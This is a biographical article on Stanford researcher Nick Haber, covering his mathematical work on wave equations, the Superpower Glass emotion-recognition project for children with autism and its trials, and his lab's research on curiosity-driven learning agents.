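# Nick Haber: from mathematics to learning machines and the study of AI in mental health

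## Mathematics at Brown and Stanford, and a first computer vision company

Nick Haber is an assistant professor at the Stanford Graduate School of Education, with a courtesy appointment in computer science, and leads the Stanford Autonomous Agents Lab, which builds artificial systems that learn somewhat as young children do. Haber's work draws attention because much of it concerns what software can safely do for people who need help. Haber co-founded a project that gave children with autism smart glasses to help them read faces, and also co-wrote a 2025 study, listed on the school's profile page, *Nicholas Haber*, which found that chatbots cannot safely replace mental health providers.

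Machine learning means building software that learns a task from examples or experience instead of following hand-written rules. Computer vision applies machine learning to images and video, for example to find a face and classify its expression. A large language model (LLM) learns from large amounts of text to produce language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on LLMs.

Haber earned an Sc.B. in mathematics and economics from Brown University in 2008 and a Ph.D. in mathematics from Stanford in 2013, according to *Nicholas Haber*, a profile from Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute. András Vasy was his primary doctoral advisor, and Stanford's library record also names Simon Brendle, Rafe Mazzeo and Akshay Venkatesh as advisors.

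### Where a wave is rough

Haber's doctorate was about partial differential equations, which relate the rates at which a quantity changes in time and in space. The wave equation, for example, determines how a disturbance will spread across a drumhead, given the drumhead's current state. Solutions need not be smooth, and mathematicians measure how smooth they are by Sobolev order. Loosely, a function has order $s$ near a point if it has $s$ derivatives there whose squares have a finite integral, and $s$ can be a fraction. Near the jump, a function that jumps from 0 to 1 has every order below 1/2, but not 1/2 itself.

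Microlocal analysis describes where a function is rough and in which directions. At the edge of a shadow on a wall, for example, brightness changes abruptly across the edge but smoothly along it. A list of rough points would omit this difference, so the wavefront set pairs each point with the directions in which the function is rough there.

Haber's thesis, *Microlocal analysis of lagrangian submanifolds of radial points* (2013), uses a correspondence between quantum and classical physics. One treats the equation as a quantum system and learns about its solutions from the motion of the matching classical system, much as one can work out where light goes by drawing rays. J. J. Duistermaat and Lars Hörmander made this precise in 1972. In the equation $Pu = f$, $P$ is the operator, $f$ is whatever drives the wave and $u$ is the solution. The leading part of $P$, its principal symbol, works like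 the energy function of classical mechanics and defines a flow through positions and frequencies. Duistermaat and Hörmander's theorem concerns the paths of this flow on which the symbol is zero, which are light rays for the wave equation. Where $f$ is smooth, a solution that is rough at one point of such a path is rough all along it.

The theorem gives no information at a radial point, where the flow changes only the size of a frequency, not its position or direction. The wavefront set does not record size, so the whole path corresponds to a single position and direction, and the theorem reduces to the statement that if $u$ is rough there, then it is rough there. Haber studied the case in which radial points fill a Lagrangian submanifold, the largest set they can fill under a mild condition on the symbol. In that case, the nearby paths either all run into the submanifold or all run out of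 it.

### The threshold

Haber and Vasy (2011), in *Propagation of singularities around a Lagrangian submanifold of radial points*, proved that one can still draw conclusions at a radial point, and that these conclusions differ in kind above and below a critical order of regularity, $s_0$. For an order $s$ below $s_0$, if $f is regular enough near the point and $u$ has order $s$ on the paths that join the point to its surroundings, then $u$ also has order $s$ at the point.

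Above $s_0$ the surrounding paths stop mattering. One must know in advance that $u$ has, at the point itself, an order slightly better than $s_0$, and it then follows that $u$ is as regular there as $f$ permits. If $f$ is zero, $u$ is perfectly smooth at the point. (For the widest class of operators the single number becomes two, and the theorem is silent about orders between them.)

A single variable is enough to see why there should be a threshold at all. Haber (2012), in *A normal form around a Lagrangian submanifold of radial points*, showed that near a radial point of this kind the operator reduces, after a generalised change of coordinates, to $zD_z + p_0(y)$. Here $D_z$ is the derivative in $z$ divided by $i$, and $p_0$ is a smooth function of the remaining variables. Drop those variables, set $p_0 = 0$, and the equation $Pu = 0$ becomes

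$$z\,u'(z) = 0.$$

Any solution is constant on each side of zero. If the two constants differ, $u$ has a jump, so it has every order below 1/2 but none higher. If they are equal, $u$ is constant everywhere and so smooth. The threshold is 1/2 because any solution with an order even slightly above that must be smooth. For $z\,u' = a\,u$, the typical rough solution is $z^a$ on one side of zero and 0 on the other, and the threshold is $a + 1/2$.

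In the simpler of the two cases, the general formula is $s_0 = r + (m-1)/2$, where $m$ is the order of the operator. The number $r$ compares the part of $P$ that makes waves grow or decay with the rate at which the flow changes the size of frequencies. The equation $z\,u' = 0$ has $m = 1$ and $r = 1/2$.

The proof shows where the switch comes from. Haber and Vasy adapted a standard device, the positive commutator argument, which uses an auxiliary operator $A$ that picks out a small region around the point. The expression $\langle u, (AP - P^*A)u\rangle$ is then evaluated in two ways. One uses what is known about $f$ to bound it, and the other uses algebra to rewrite it as a sum of squares plus error terms. The squares measure how regular $u$ is at the point, so the goal is to bound them. Normally the squares can come from the flow across the edge of the region. At a radial point there is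 no such flow, so they have to come from a weight that grows with frequency. This growth has to be balanced against the growth or decay that $P$ produces, and the balance changes sign at $s_0$.

Earlier results of this type, by Richard Melrose and by Vasy, applied to the whole submanifold at once and required regularity all the way around it. Haber and Vasy needed assumptions only in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the point being studied. Their local result can therefore handle a solution that is rough at one end of the radial set and smooth at the other, which the global results cannot. Haber's 2012 paper added that the nearby paths approach their limits smoothly, and that the Lagrangian case avoids the resonances that complicate the study of isolated radial rays.

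### Black holes and quantum fields

Stanford Bio-X, an interdisciplinary institute with which Haber is affiliated, describes his graduate work as being about waves in complex media "such as the space around a black hole". This fairly describes an application, though the theorem's hypotheses do not involve a black hole. Vasy had encountered radial sets of this kind in a study of Kerr–de Sitter spaces, which model a rotating black hole in an expanding universe, and the 2011 theorem is a local version of results from that study.

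In *The Feynman propagator on perturbations of Minkowski space*, Gell-Redman, Haber and Vasy (2014) applied a threshold to a problem from quantum field theory. Solving a wave equation with a source requires a propagator, a rule that turns the source into a wave. Duistermaat and Hörmander had shown that choosing a propagator means choosing which way roughness travels along each of two families of paths, so there are four propagators. The retarded propagator sends everything towards the future, like ripples from a stone. The Feynman propagator, which quantum field theory needs, follows the flow in both families, towards the future in one and towards the past in the other.

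The 1972 construction determined each propagator only up to a smooth error. Gell-Redman and colleagues obtained an exact Feynman propagator for spacetimes close to Minkowski space, the flat spacetime of special relativity. They used spaces of functions whose required order is above the threshold at one end of the paths and below it at the other. The choice of which ends are above and which are below determines which of the four propagators they obtain. For small sources, they also solved a wave equation with an added cubic term, a first step towards interacting fields.

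The 2011 estimate is still used as a model. Molodyk and Vasy (2025), in *The Feynman propagator for massive Klein-Gordon fields on radiative asymptotically flat spacetimes*, extended the Feynman construction to fields with mass on spacetimes that contain gravitational radiation, which the 2014 framework handles poorly. The flow there is more complicated, and a chain of paths can leave a radial set and return to it. Molodyk and Vasy therefore proved a new estimate "in the spirit of Haber-Vasy" that brings regularity into one radial point at a time, and extended it to saddles, where some paths run in and others run out. Vasy is an author of both papers, so this doesn't show that the estimate is widely used, but it does suggest that its locality, which could have seemed a technical refinement in 2011, was what made it valuable.

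The 2014 paper gives Haber's address as the Mathematical Sciences Research Institute in Berkeley and McGill University in Montreal, with no job title. Haber's Stanford Autonomous Agents Lab biography lists only two postdoctoral posts, both later and at Stanford, so it is unclear what positions Haber held at the earlier institutions.

### Sension

By the time that paper came out, Haber had taken up a quite different subject. According to an author's note to *Upgraded Google Glass Helps Autistic Kids "See" Emotions*, a 2020 IEEE Spectrum article by the team behind the autism glasses, Haber was "working on machine learning and computer vision" in 2013, the year of the doctorate. Haber's company at about that time was Sension. Catalin Voss, a Stanford undergraduate from near Heidelberg, had founded it as a freshman at StartX, Stanford's startup accelerator, according to the Wall Lab's *Catalin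 Voss*. Jonathan Yan, a student in the same class, managed product and distribution.

According to The Stanford Daily's *Voss '16 respected in Silicon Valley, founded Sension startup* (2013), the idea came from a "flipped" class, in which students watch lectures at home. Voss and Yan had mixed feelings about the class and blamed the way people and computers interact. Their solution was software that would monitor the student through a webcam. If the student seemed to be falling asleep or losing focus, the software would ask a question and, depending on the answer, skip ahead or explain the missed concept again.

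Pacific Standard's *How a 19-Year-Old Is Teaching Your Laptop...* describes how the software read a face. It located up to 100 points and compared the result with a database of expressions. The positions of the points gave the shape of the face, which is enough to tell a smile from a frown. The software also measured texture, such as the wrinkling of a forehead when the eyebrows go up, which helps to identify surprise. A company called Mindflash licensed the technology for workplace training, where it produced a second-by-second "engagement score" averaged over a group of at least five people on camera.

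It is hard to judge how well the scores tracked attention. A bored expression is indirect evidence of inattention, and neither The Stanford Daily nor Pacific Standard reports a comparison of the scores with what viewers had learned. The demonstration that Pacific Standard's reporter watched yielded no data because only one person was in front of the camera.

Haber's role at Sension is thinly documented. Several Stanford profiles say that Haber "worked on Sension" after the doctorate, but they use nearly identical wording, so they count as one source, and they give no role or dates. Yan told The Stanford Daily in October 2013 that "we have Ph.D.s working for us", without naming any. The Stanford Daily's *Autism Glass Project kicks off* (2015) and Scientific American's *Autism Glass Takes Top Student Health Tech Prize* both credit Voss with the original emotion recognition software. The most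 likely reading is that Haber joined a product whose core already existed. The profiles also don't explain why a specialist in wave equations went to work on faces; Stanford Bio-X mentions only a transition to machine learning.

Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and a small display, had only just come out in 2013. In the October interview, Yan said that Sension had ported its code to Glass to recognise emotions in real time. Yan had children with autism in mind as the users. Voss later described a version to Pacific Standard in which words such as "happy", "angry" or "losing interest" would flash up on the display as the wearer looked at someone.

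Voss sold Sension to GAIA System Solutions, a Japanese company that wanted its face tracking for a safety feature to alert sleepy or distracted drivers, Scientific American reported. Toyota owned most of GAIA, according to *Catalin Voss*, a profile Lemelson-MIT published when Voss won its student award in 2016. Neither account gives the price or date of the sale. The Glass software was running in 2013, and Pacific Standard still described Sension as a going concern around the start of Voss's third year at Stanford, in 2014, so events were less tidy than in Scientific American's account, where Voss sold the company and then turned to autism. Haber may well have left before the sale, since the Wall Lab's *Nick Haber* says he joined the Stanford laboratory of Dennis Wall, a researcher looking for new autism therapies, in August 2014.

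## Smart glasses for children with autism

Dennis Wall's laboratory was already building computer vision models to detect autism from short home videos. In *‘Superpower Glass’ helps kids with autism to read emotions*, Wall (2018) recalls that Voss, who was trying out expression recognition on Google Glass, approached him first. Wall, Voss, Haber and two senior advisers then developed the idea together. They called the research effort the Autism Glass Project, and the children who tested the system named it Superpower Glass.

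Stanford University's project page lists Voss as founder and Haber as co-founder. Wall, a professor of pediatrics, was the principal investigator. The advisers, who were co-principal investigators, were two emeritus professors, the computer scientist Terry Winograd and the psychiatrist Carl Feinstein, who had founded Stanford's autism center. Haber held a Walter V. and Idun Berry Postdoctoral Fellowship and also worked on artificial curiosity at the same time.

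Many children with autism struggle to make eye contact and to read expressions. The standard treatment is applied behavior analysis, in which a trained therapist teaches skills through repeated practice. Haber, Voss and colleagues (2020) report in *A Wearable Social Interaction Aid for Children with Autism* that the wait for this treatment can be up to 18 months. Therapists often teach emotions with flash cards, but a child can learn the wrong thing from them. In Psychiatric News' *Smart Glasses May Help Children With Autism Recognize Emotions* (2019), Wall explained that if the man on the card has a beard, the child may connect the beard with the emotion. Glasses worn at home could let children practice on their own family's faces without a therapist present.

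The team wanted children to learn the skill and then put the glasses away. Haber and colleagues called the device "a learning tool, not a prosthesis", and Voss had told The Stanford Daily in 2015 that the team wanted to avoid "building a prosthesis at all costs". By this standard, the glasses succeed only if a child's improvement lasts after the child stops wearing them.

### How the system works

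The camera on the glasses points at whoever the child is looking at. Google Glass overheats if it analyses much video itself, so it sends the video to an Android phone over a private wireless link. Voss, Washington and colleagues (2016), in *Superpower Glass*, describe a stream of 30 greyscale images a second, each 320 by 194 pixels. The phone can find a face in these images, but they show little detail, so it sends the face's position to the glasses, which return a close-up cropped from a sharper image.

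The phone converts the face into a list of numbers that describe the directions of the edges in each small patch of the image. A classifier uses these numbers to choose among eight expressions: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise, disgust, contempt (which the children knew as "meh") and neutral. The team trained the classifier on public databases of labelled faces and on its own recordings.

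Some people look angry when they are not. Haber was first author of a 2016 paper on neutral subtraction, the team's remedy for this problem. The system estimates what a person's face looks like at rest, $x_0$, and classifies the difference $x - x_0$ instead of the observed face, $x$. In an example from IEEE Spectrum, this keeps the system from classifying a grandfather with a permanently furrowed brow as always angry.

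Software that is right about 98% of people can still fail every time on the other 2%, and it would not help a child whose parents are among them. The team therefore calibrated the classifier to each family member, which took about five minutes. The relative acted out expressions, and the software adjusted its weights to fit them. A penalty for moving far from the general model kept these few examples from overriding what the software had learned before.

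The child sees the result as an emoticon at the edge of vision, hears it as a word through a bone-conduction speaker, or both. A green box lights up whenever the system finds a face. Voss and colleagues added this kind of indicator after laboratory sessions in which children could not tell whether the software had lost track of a face or detected a neutral expression. The phone also saves the video and marks emotional moments in colour, so a parent can find an argument from earlier in the day and discuss it with the child.

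Families could use the glasses during ordinary activities or play one of two games. In "Capture the Smile", the child tries to provoke a given emotion in someone else, and the classifier detects whether that person expresses it. In "Guess the Emotion", a parent acts out an expression and records the child's answer on the phone. Because the second game does not use the classifier, it is harder to credit any benefit of the system to its artificial intelligence.

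Haber and colleagues also hoped that the recordings would measure social behaviour directly, for example by showing how often a child looks towards a parent who is speaking, so that clinicians could track progress without a visit. In 2016 Haber, then a postdoc, told Scientific American, "We dream of telling how anxious someone is." Superpower Glass did not attempt this. Its eight categories are expressions that people can act out on request, but anxiety may not show on a person's face.

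### From the laboratory to the home

Many children with autism are unusually sensitive to sights and sounds, so the team first had to find out whether they would wear the glasses. In *Feasibility Testing of a Wearable Behavioral Aid for Social Learning*, Daniels, Haber and colleagues (2018) tested 43 children in the laboratory, 23 with autism and 20 without, and all wore the glasses comfortably.

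The children also named the emotions in 125 photographs of faces, divided into three batches. During the second batch, the glasses gave the right answer three seconds after each photograph appeared. Among the 33 children with usable results, accuracy rose in both groups. The researchers had programmed the answers in advance, so the pilot tested the cues and not the recognition software. All the children went through the same three batches, so practice could also explain any improvement that remained in the third.

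The children with autism named emotions about as well as the other children, which was an awkward result for the project. The groups differed in which emotions they confused, and a classifier given only a child's pattern of mistakes picked the right group for 24 of the 33 children (72.7%). Clear, posed photographs are easier to read than faces in daily life, so the result does not show that these children read faces well outside the test. But it suggests that naming emotions may not be what they most need help with.

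Voss and colleagues then lent prototypes to 12 families for a four-month design trial. Parents reported more eye contact, and one child's teacher, who did not know about the study, noticed it too. But the children's interest declined steadily, and they stopped using the glasses when the devices became too warm.

A more formal home study followed, described in *Exploratory study examining the at-home feasibility of a wearable tool* (2018). Daniels, Schwartz and colleagues enrolled 24 children in 2016 and asked each family to use the glasses for at least three 20-minute sessions a week. Five families withdrew, and the team excluded five more for using the glasses too little. The results come from the remaining 14, so they overstate how well the glasses worked if families who saw no benefit were more likely to give up.

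The main measure was the Social Responsiveness Scale, a 65-item questionnaire on which parents rate their child's social difficulties. Scores above 75 count as severe. The average fell from 80.07 to 72.93, a drop of 7.14 points, although the paper's text also gives the drop as 7.38. No child's score got worse. The team also devised the Emotion Guessing Game, in which a researcher acts out 40 expressions for the child to name. The 11 children who took this test at the start and end of the study improved from an average of 28.45 correct answers to 38.00. Parents in 12 of the 14 families noticed more eye contact.

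The study had no control group, and Daniels and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate the effect of the glasses from the effects of growing older or of parents' expectations. The guessing game was also an imperfect measure, because children played it at check-in visits as well, which gave them practice, and because the researcher who acted out the expressions knew what the team hoped to find.

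Families used the glasses for about 40 minutes a week on average, although the team had asked for at least 60, and children who had the glasses for longer did not improve measurably more. Daniels and colleagues suggested that the system might have worked equally well for everyone, however long they had it. The same pattern would appear if the scores had improved for reasons unrelated to the glasses, and 14 children were too few to distinguish these explanations.

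### The randomised trial

In the next study, between November 2016 and April 2018, the team randomly assigned 71 children aged 6 to 12 to two groups. All were already receiving behavioural therapy, which 40 continued with the glasses and 31, the control group, continued without them. The children with glasses were to use them in four 20-minute sessions a week for six weeks, three with family and one with their therapist. *JAMA Pediatrics* published the results in March 2019, with Voss as first author and Haber among the co-authors.

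HealthExec's *AI-driven wearable acts as social guide for children with autism* lists the four main measures. Two of them, the Social Responsiveness Scale and the Emotion Guessing Game, came from the home study. The others were a standard emotion recognition test from the NEPSY-II battery and the socialization section of the Vineland Adaptive Behavior Scales, which rates how a child manages with other people in everyday life. Because testing four measures raises the chance of a false positive, the team divided the usual significance threshold of .05 by four and required a P-value below .0125.

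Only the Vineland result passed the threshold. The treated children gained 4.58 points more than the controls (P = .005) on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The effect is modest, at a little under a third of a standard deviation. Judging by the P-value, the data are compatible with a difference of anywhere from about 1.4 to 7.8 points. The other three measures favoured the glasses but missed the threshold.

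Those three included both measures that had improved so much in the home study. The trial was shorter, and a study of 71 children can miss a modest effect. Still, neither measure improved significantly more than it did in the controls, so much of the earlier improvement probably came from something other than the glasses. Neither test of emotion recognition showed a significant benefit, even though the cues were supposed to teach that skill.

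The evidence for the Vineland gain also has weaknesses. According to Syfrah (2018), which reproduces the trial's entry in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, the staff who assessed the children did not know which group each child was in. But the Vineland scores relied on parents' reports, and parents knew their child's group because the controls had no dummy glasses. In *Tech firm’s ‘Superpower Glass’ for autism not so super, experts say* (Furfaro, 2019), the neuroscientist Rebecca Jones pointed out that seeing a child in the glasses could by itself change how a parent judged the child's behaviour. Her own research had found that merely taking part in a study affects parents' answers.

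Furfaro reports that 19 of the 71 children dropped out before the treatment phase ended and another 16 before the follow-up ended. The team analyzed every child in their randomly assigned group, which is the right approach but cannot make up for the missing scores. Children who had the glasses used them for only about half the recommended time. This could mean that fuller use would have helped more, or that children didn't like wearing them much.

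The Vineland gain had disappeared six weeks after treatment ended. For many treatments this would be a reason to continue, but Superpower Glass was supposed to leave children with a skill they could use unaided, and on the evidence of this trial it did not.

A smaller concern is that the team registered the trial in June 2018, two months after the last child's final visit, so the registry entry cannot prove that the team chose the main measures before the data came in. The entry lists three primary measures and puts the NEPSY-II test among the secondary ones, whereas the published paper counts four primary measures. The main result's p-value of .005 passes the significance threshold with either count.

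Jonathan Green, a child psychiatrist at the University of Manchester, described the work to Furfaro as "science's use as a marketing exercise". This seems too harsh for a trial that assigned children at random, corrected for multiple measures and reported three that fell short. But there were financial interests, since Wall had founded Cognoa, which stood to sell the therapy, and Google supplied the glasses. Wall and colleagues declined to comment for Furfaro's article.

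Connie Kasari, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, questioned the premise. She said most children with autism can recognise emotions but don't know how to interpret them in context or what to do about them. The laboratory pilot had also suggested this. An emoticon can label a mother's face as angry, but it doesn't show the child why she is angry or how to respond. The parent's later review of the video might, but the trial did not test this separately.

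The trial also did not test the glasses on the children with the strongest claim to need them, those still waiting for therapy. Long waits were the starting point of the argument for the project, but every child in the trial was already receiving therapy. Stanford Children's Health's *Google Glass Helps Kids with Autism Read Facial Expressions, Stanford Study Finds* mentions a plan to study newly diagnosed children on waiting lists, and Wall still described such a study as a future step after the trial was published.

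### After the trial

In 2020, Haber, Voss and Wall wrote in IEEE Spectrum that they were confident the system worked, "but to be honest, we don't really know why". The emotion labels might help, the green box might reward children for looking at faces, or families might simply be spending more time together.

A new trial was already comparing the first two explanations. According to the registry record of Stanford University's *Investigation of Mechanisms of Action in Superpower Glass*, children aged 4 to 8 were to use one of two versions of the software for four weeks, one designed to get them to look at faces and the other to help them recognise emotions. Because both groups would have had glasses, the trial could not have ruled out the third explanation. It began in September 2019 and ended early because of COVID-19, with 20 participants enrolled, too few to detect a modest difference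 between the versions.

Two weeks after the *JAMA Pediatrics* paper appeared, Wall's company, Cognoa (2019), announced that Stanford had licensed the technology exclusively to it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already given the planned therapy Breakthrough Device status, which speeds up review but does not authorise sale. Muoio's *Stanford Medicine licenses Google Glass-based autism tech to Cognoa* reports that Cognoa intended to move the therapy to ordinary phones. This would have made the therapy less dependent on Google, which had stopped making the consumer version of Glass in 2015 and later sold Glass only to businesses. Google ended those sales in March 2023 and support that September, according to its *Glass Enterprise Edition Announcement FAQ* (2023).

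Eglovitch (2021), in *FDA authorizes new device to help diagnose pediatric autism*, reported that the FDA had authorised a different Cognoa product, software that helps doctors diagnose autism in children aged 18 months to 5 years. In a letter, the FDA (2025) cleared Canvas Dx, which is also a diagnostic aid. It is unclear whether Cognoa ever submitted the therapy based on Superpower Glass for clearance.

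## Artificial curiosity and the Stanford Autonomous Agents Lab

During the autism trials, Haber held a second postdoctoral post at Stanford, in the NeuroAI Lab led by the psychologist Daniel Yamins. Haber's Stanford Autonomous Agents Lab biography describes the work there as "building curiosity within artificial intelligence". The work was inspired by infants, who constantly do things like bang two blocks together without being rewarded for it, and learn from this play how objects behave. Haber and Yamins wanted to build a machine that could learn in the same way.

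An agent is a program that chooses actions in an environment and learns from what follows. Usually a programmer supplies a reward, such as points in a video game, and the agent learns to choose actions that earn more of it. An agent with intrinsic motivation, or curiosity, has no outside goal and generates its own reward, for example when it encounters or learns something new. Many curious agents contain a world model, which predicts what will happen next, and calculate their reward from how accurate its predictions are.

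### An agent that seeks its own errors

In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (2018), Haber, Mrowca and colleagues placed an agent in a simulated room ten metres square with one or two simple solids, such as cones and cylinders. The agent was a sphere with a camera and had no task. It could turn, move forwards or backwards, and push or twist any object in view within two metres.

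Predicting the next camera image pixel by pixel is hard, so in the main version the world model instead had to infer an action from the images before and after it. For example, if a cylinder had rolled to the left, the model had to work out what push sent it there.

A second network, the self-model, estimated how large the world model's errors would be over the next several steps if the agent took a given action $a$. The sum of these expected errors is a score, $\sigma(a)$, and the agent chose its actions with probability

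$$\pi(a) \propto e^{\beta\sigma(a)},$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed number that sets how strongly high scores win out. The agent therefore tended to do whatever its world model would handle worst. The world model then trained on the results and improved, which made those actions less attractive and others more so. "Self-aware" in the paper's title means no more than this: one network estimates the errors of another.

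The agent's behaviour developed in stages that nobody had programmed. At first the agent mostly moved itself around, and the world model's error fell as it learned the effects of that movement. Then the error rose because the agent had begun to interact with the objects, which are harder to predict. The curious agent had an object within reach in 61.1% of frames, compared with 0.4% for an agent that acted at random. When there were two objects in the room, an agent whose self-model predicted 40 steps ahead went on to gather both and push them around together, but an agent whose self-model predicted only five steps ahead did not.

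Curiosity also improved what the networks learned. On tests with an object in reach, the curious agent's world model inferred the force of a push correctly 51.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the same network trained on random actions. Haber and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the agents' visual features to identify which of 16 shapes was in view. Accuracy was 28.5% with the curious agent's features and 12.3% with the random agent's, compared with about 6% for guessing. The comparison is fair because the two agents differed only in how they chose actions. But 28.5% is still poor for plain geometric solids, so the experiment is better evidence that curiosity helps an agent collect useful data than that this agent learns to see well.

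### Noise and progress

Agents that seek out prediction errors have a serious flaw, which is that they can fixate on pure noise. Such an agent may never look away from a television showing static, because no amount of training will let it predict the next frame. Researchers call this the white-noise problem. The 2018 agent had a version of it. When it pressed an object straight into the floor, the object stayed put however hard it pushed, so the agent could not infer the force from the images and had a permanent source of error.

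Haber and colleagues tried an existing remedy, in which the world model predicts a compressed description of the scene rather than the scene itself. They could not tell whether it fully solved the problem, and the agent that used it had an object within reach in only 12.8% of frames. They suggested rewarding progress in learning instead, an idea that Jürgen Schmidhuber, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and others had already developed.

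Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, made this practical for large neural networks. Haber and Yamins were the paper's last two authors and contributed equally. Ideally, an agent's reward for an observation would be the resulting fall in the world model's error on everything it might later have to predict. The agent cannot calculate this, because it does not know what it will meet, and a full check after every step would take too long. Kim and colleagues substituted the improvement the model has already made on what the agent is now observing. The agent keeps an older and a newer copy of its world model, and its reward is

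$$r = \mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{old}}) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{new}}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the numbers a copy has learned, and $\mathcal{L}$ is that copy's prediction error. After each training step, the older copy moves slightly towards the newer one:

$$\theta_{\text{old}} \leftarrow \gamma\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{new}}.$$

Kim and colleagues called the method γ-Progress and used $\gamma = 0.9995$ throughout. With this value, the older copy is an average of past models in which the weight of each one halves about every 1,400 steps. Earlier methods compared the current model with the one from a fixed number of steps before, which meant storing every model in between. With large networks, going back more than three steps was impractical, and models so close together hardly differ. The running average needs only one extra copy, however far back it reaches.

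A toy example with invented numbers shows the difference between the two kinds of curiosity. Suppose an agent can watch one of three objects:

| Object | Older copy's error | Newer copy's error | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Learnable | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Mastered | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for error keeps watching noise, while an agent rewarded for progress watches a learnable object only as long as it is still learning from it. Once the newer copy of its model stops improving, the older copy catches up and the reward falls to zero.

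To test the method, Kim and colleagues put an agent that could only turn at the centre of a virtual room. In one quarter of the room, balls stayed still, in another they moved back and forth, and in a third they moved at random. In the fourth they behaved like living things, for example by chasing each other or playing peekaboo with the agent. The balls had no faces, so only their movement set them apart.

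γ-Progress, the agent rewarded for progress, spent much more time on the lifelike balls than the other agents, although nothing in its design favoured them. Kim and colleagues scored each agent by the inverse of its final prediction error. Averaged over eight lifelike behaviours, γ-Progress scored 7.8 times as high as an agent that turned at random, and 13.8 times as high in a harder room where three of the four quarters contained noise. The agent that sought errors fixated on noise in all eight versions of the harder room, and scored worse than the random agent in both rooms.

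These averages are imprecise (the standard error on the 7.8 is 3.6), and the results come from the best five of ten runs. The designers also gave the agent the exact positions of the balls in view, so it didn't have to find them in an image, and told it which balls influenced each other. γ-Progress never fixated on noise, and this consistency supports the method more than the size of the gain does.

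The paper also connects curiosity with Haber's work on autism. Kim and colleagues hypothesised that autism might arise partly from differences in how children's curiosity works, and that a child's early gaze might therefore help diagnose it. In their simulations, what an agent looked at early in training usually predicted its final skill better than its early skill did. Their only human data came from a pilot in which twelve adults watched rolling robots and, like the agent, preferred the lifelike ones. They had no data from children, so the idea about autism was untested.

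### Assistant professor of education

Haber became an assistant professor of education at Stanford University on 1 September 2019, initially for four years, according to the university's *Report of the President*. The 2025 *Report of the President* records his reappointment at the same rank from January 2025 to the end of 2027. The computer science department's page also lists his courtesy appointment there but gives no start date.

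The Wall Lab's *Our People* lists Haber as an associate professor, but the lab's page about Haber lists the rank as assistant professor, as did the education school's profile in August 2026. The university's records are more authoritative, so "associate" is almost certainly a mistake.

Haber's group, the Stanford Autonomous Agents Lab, aims to build machines that learn more like people do. It also aims to use them to model how children learn and how development differs in autism, and to make learning tools "in the mold of the Autism Glass Project". An undated list of members includes Isaac Kauvar, who had recorded brain activity in mice; Logan Cross, who had studied human decision-making with brain imaging; and Chris Doyle, who had traded mortgage derivatives and co-founded a startup. The doctoral students came from both computer science and education.

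### Memory, mathematics and other minds

*Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (Kauvar, Doyle et al., 2023) used curiosity to choose which memories an agent learns from, whereas the earlier work had used it to choose actions. The team started with Dreamer, an agent that stores its experiences, trains a world model on random samples of them and then practises inside the model's predictions. In the test, the agent explored an empty arena for 500,000 steps before a magenta ball appeared. Animals investigate a new object sooner if they already know the place, which the team confirmed in its own experiments. Dreamer instead took ten times as long to touch the ball as it did when the ball was there from the start. It had seen the ball for tens of thousands of steps, but random sampling kept training the world model on memories of the empty arena.

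Curious Replay samples each stored experience $i$ in proportion to a priority,

$$p_i = c\,\beta^{v_i} + (|\mathcal{L}_i| + \epsilon)^{\alpha}.$$

The first term favours experiences the agent has trained on less often, where $v_i$ is the number of times it has trained on experience $i$ and $\beta$ is at most 1. The second favours experiences on which the world model's error, $\mathcal{L}_i$, is large. The remaining letters are constants. Kauvar and colleagues argue that seeking errors is less dangerous here than it was in 2018, because the agent only chooses among memories it already has and cannot seek out more noise.

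The agent became more than six times better at interacting with the new object. The method also set a record in 2023 on Crafter, a survival game in which each achievement unlocks others. It raised the best score from 14.5 to 19.4, though people score about 50.

In mathematics, the lab's collaborators included Gabriel Poesia and Noah Goodman, also at Stanford. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) introduced Minimo, an agent that receives only the axioms of a subject, such as arithmetic, and no human examples. It chooses its own statements to prove, aiming for ones that are hard but within its reach, much like the learnable object in the toy example.

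Minimo uses a small language model that starts with random weights and would produce gibberish on its own, so the software allows only symbols that can continue a well-formed statement. The same model then guides a search for a proof. Early on, 80% to 90% of the searches fail, often because the statement is false, but a failed search still proves other statements. An attempt to prove 2 + 1 = 0, for instance, may establish that 2 + 1 = 3. Minimo relabels that result as the goal and learns from it. Without this step, Minimo ended up proposing only easy statements.

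Over five rounds, Minimo's longest proofs in group theory grew from four steps to nine. It also got better at proving theorems from a logic textbook and a teaching game, which it had not seen in training. These theorems were elementary exercises even by the standards of 2024, and Minimo could not reuse what it had proved, so it started every proof from the axioms. It made statements harder mostly by making them longer. One of its last statements was that if $e = (g^{-1})^2$ then $e^2 = e(e(e((g^{-1})^2)))$, which is true but uninteresting.

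Difficulty, like error, turned out to be a poor guide to what is worth learning. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) later took up this problem by treating interest as something to learn. Its method searches for a scoring rule for new concepts and results that leads to the most useful theory in the long run. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) argues more generally that a reward for novelty can get an agent through a maze but is not enough for mathematics, where only some new results are interesting.

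Hypothetical Minds applies a reward for prediction to other agents. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, used an LLM to play games against or alongside programs whose strategies it did not know. The LLM writes down guesses about another player, such as "always defect", and predicts from each guess what the player will do next. A correct prediction earns $r = 1$ and a wrong one $r = -1$, and the guess's value $V$ changes by

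$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V).$$

The agent relies on a guess once its value reaches 0.7. A guess that starts at zero needs four correct predictions in a row to get there, and a single mistake then cuts its value to about 0.23. The agent can therefore drop a guess quickly when an opponent changes strategy.

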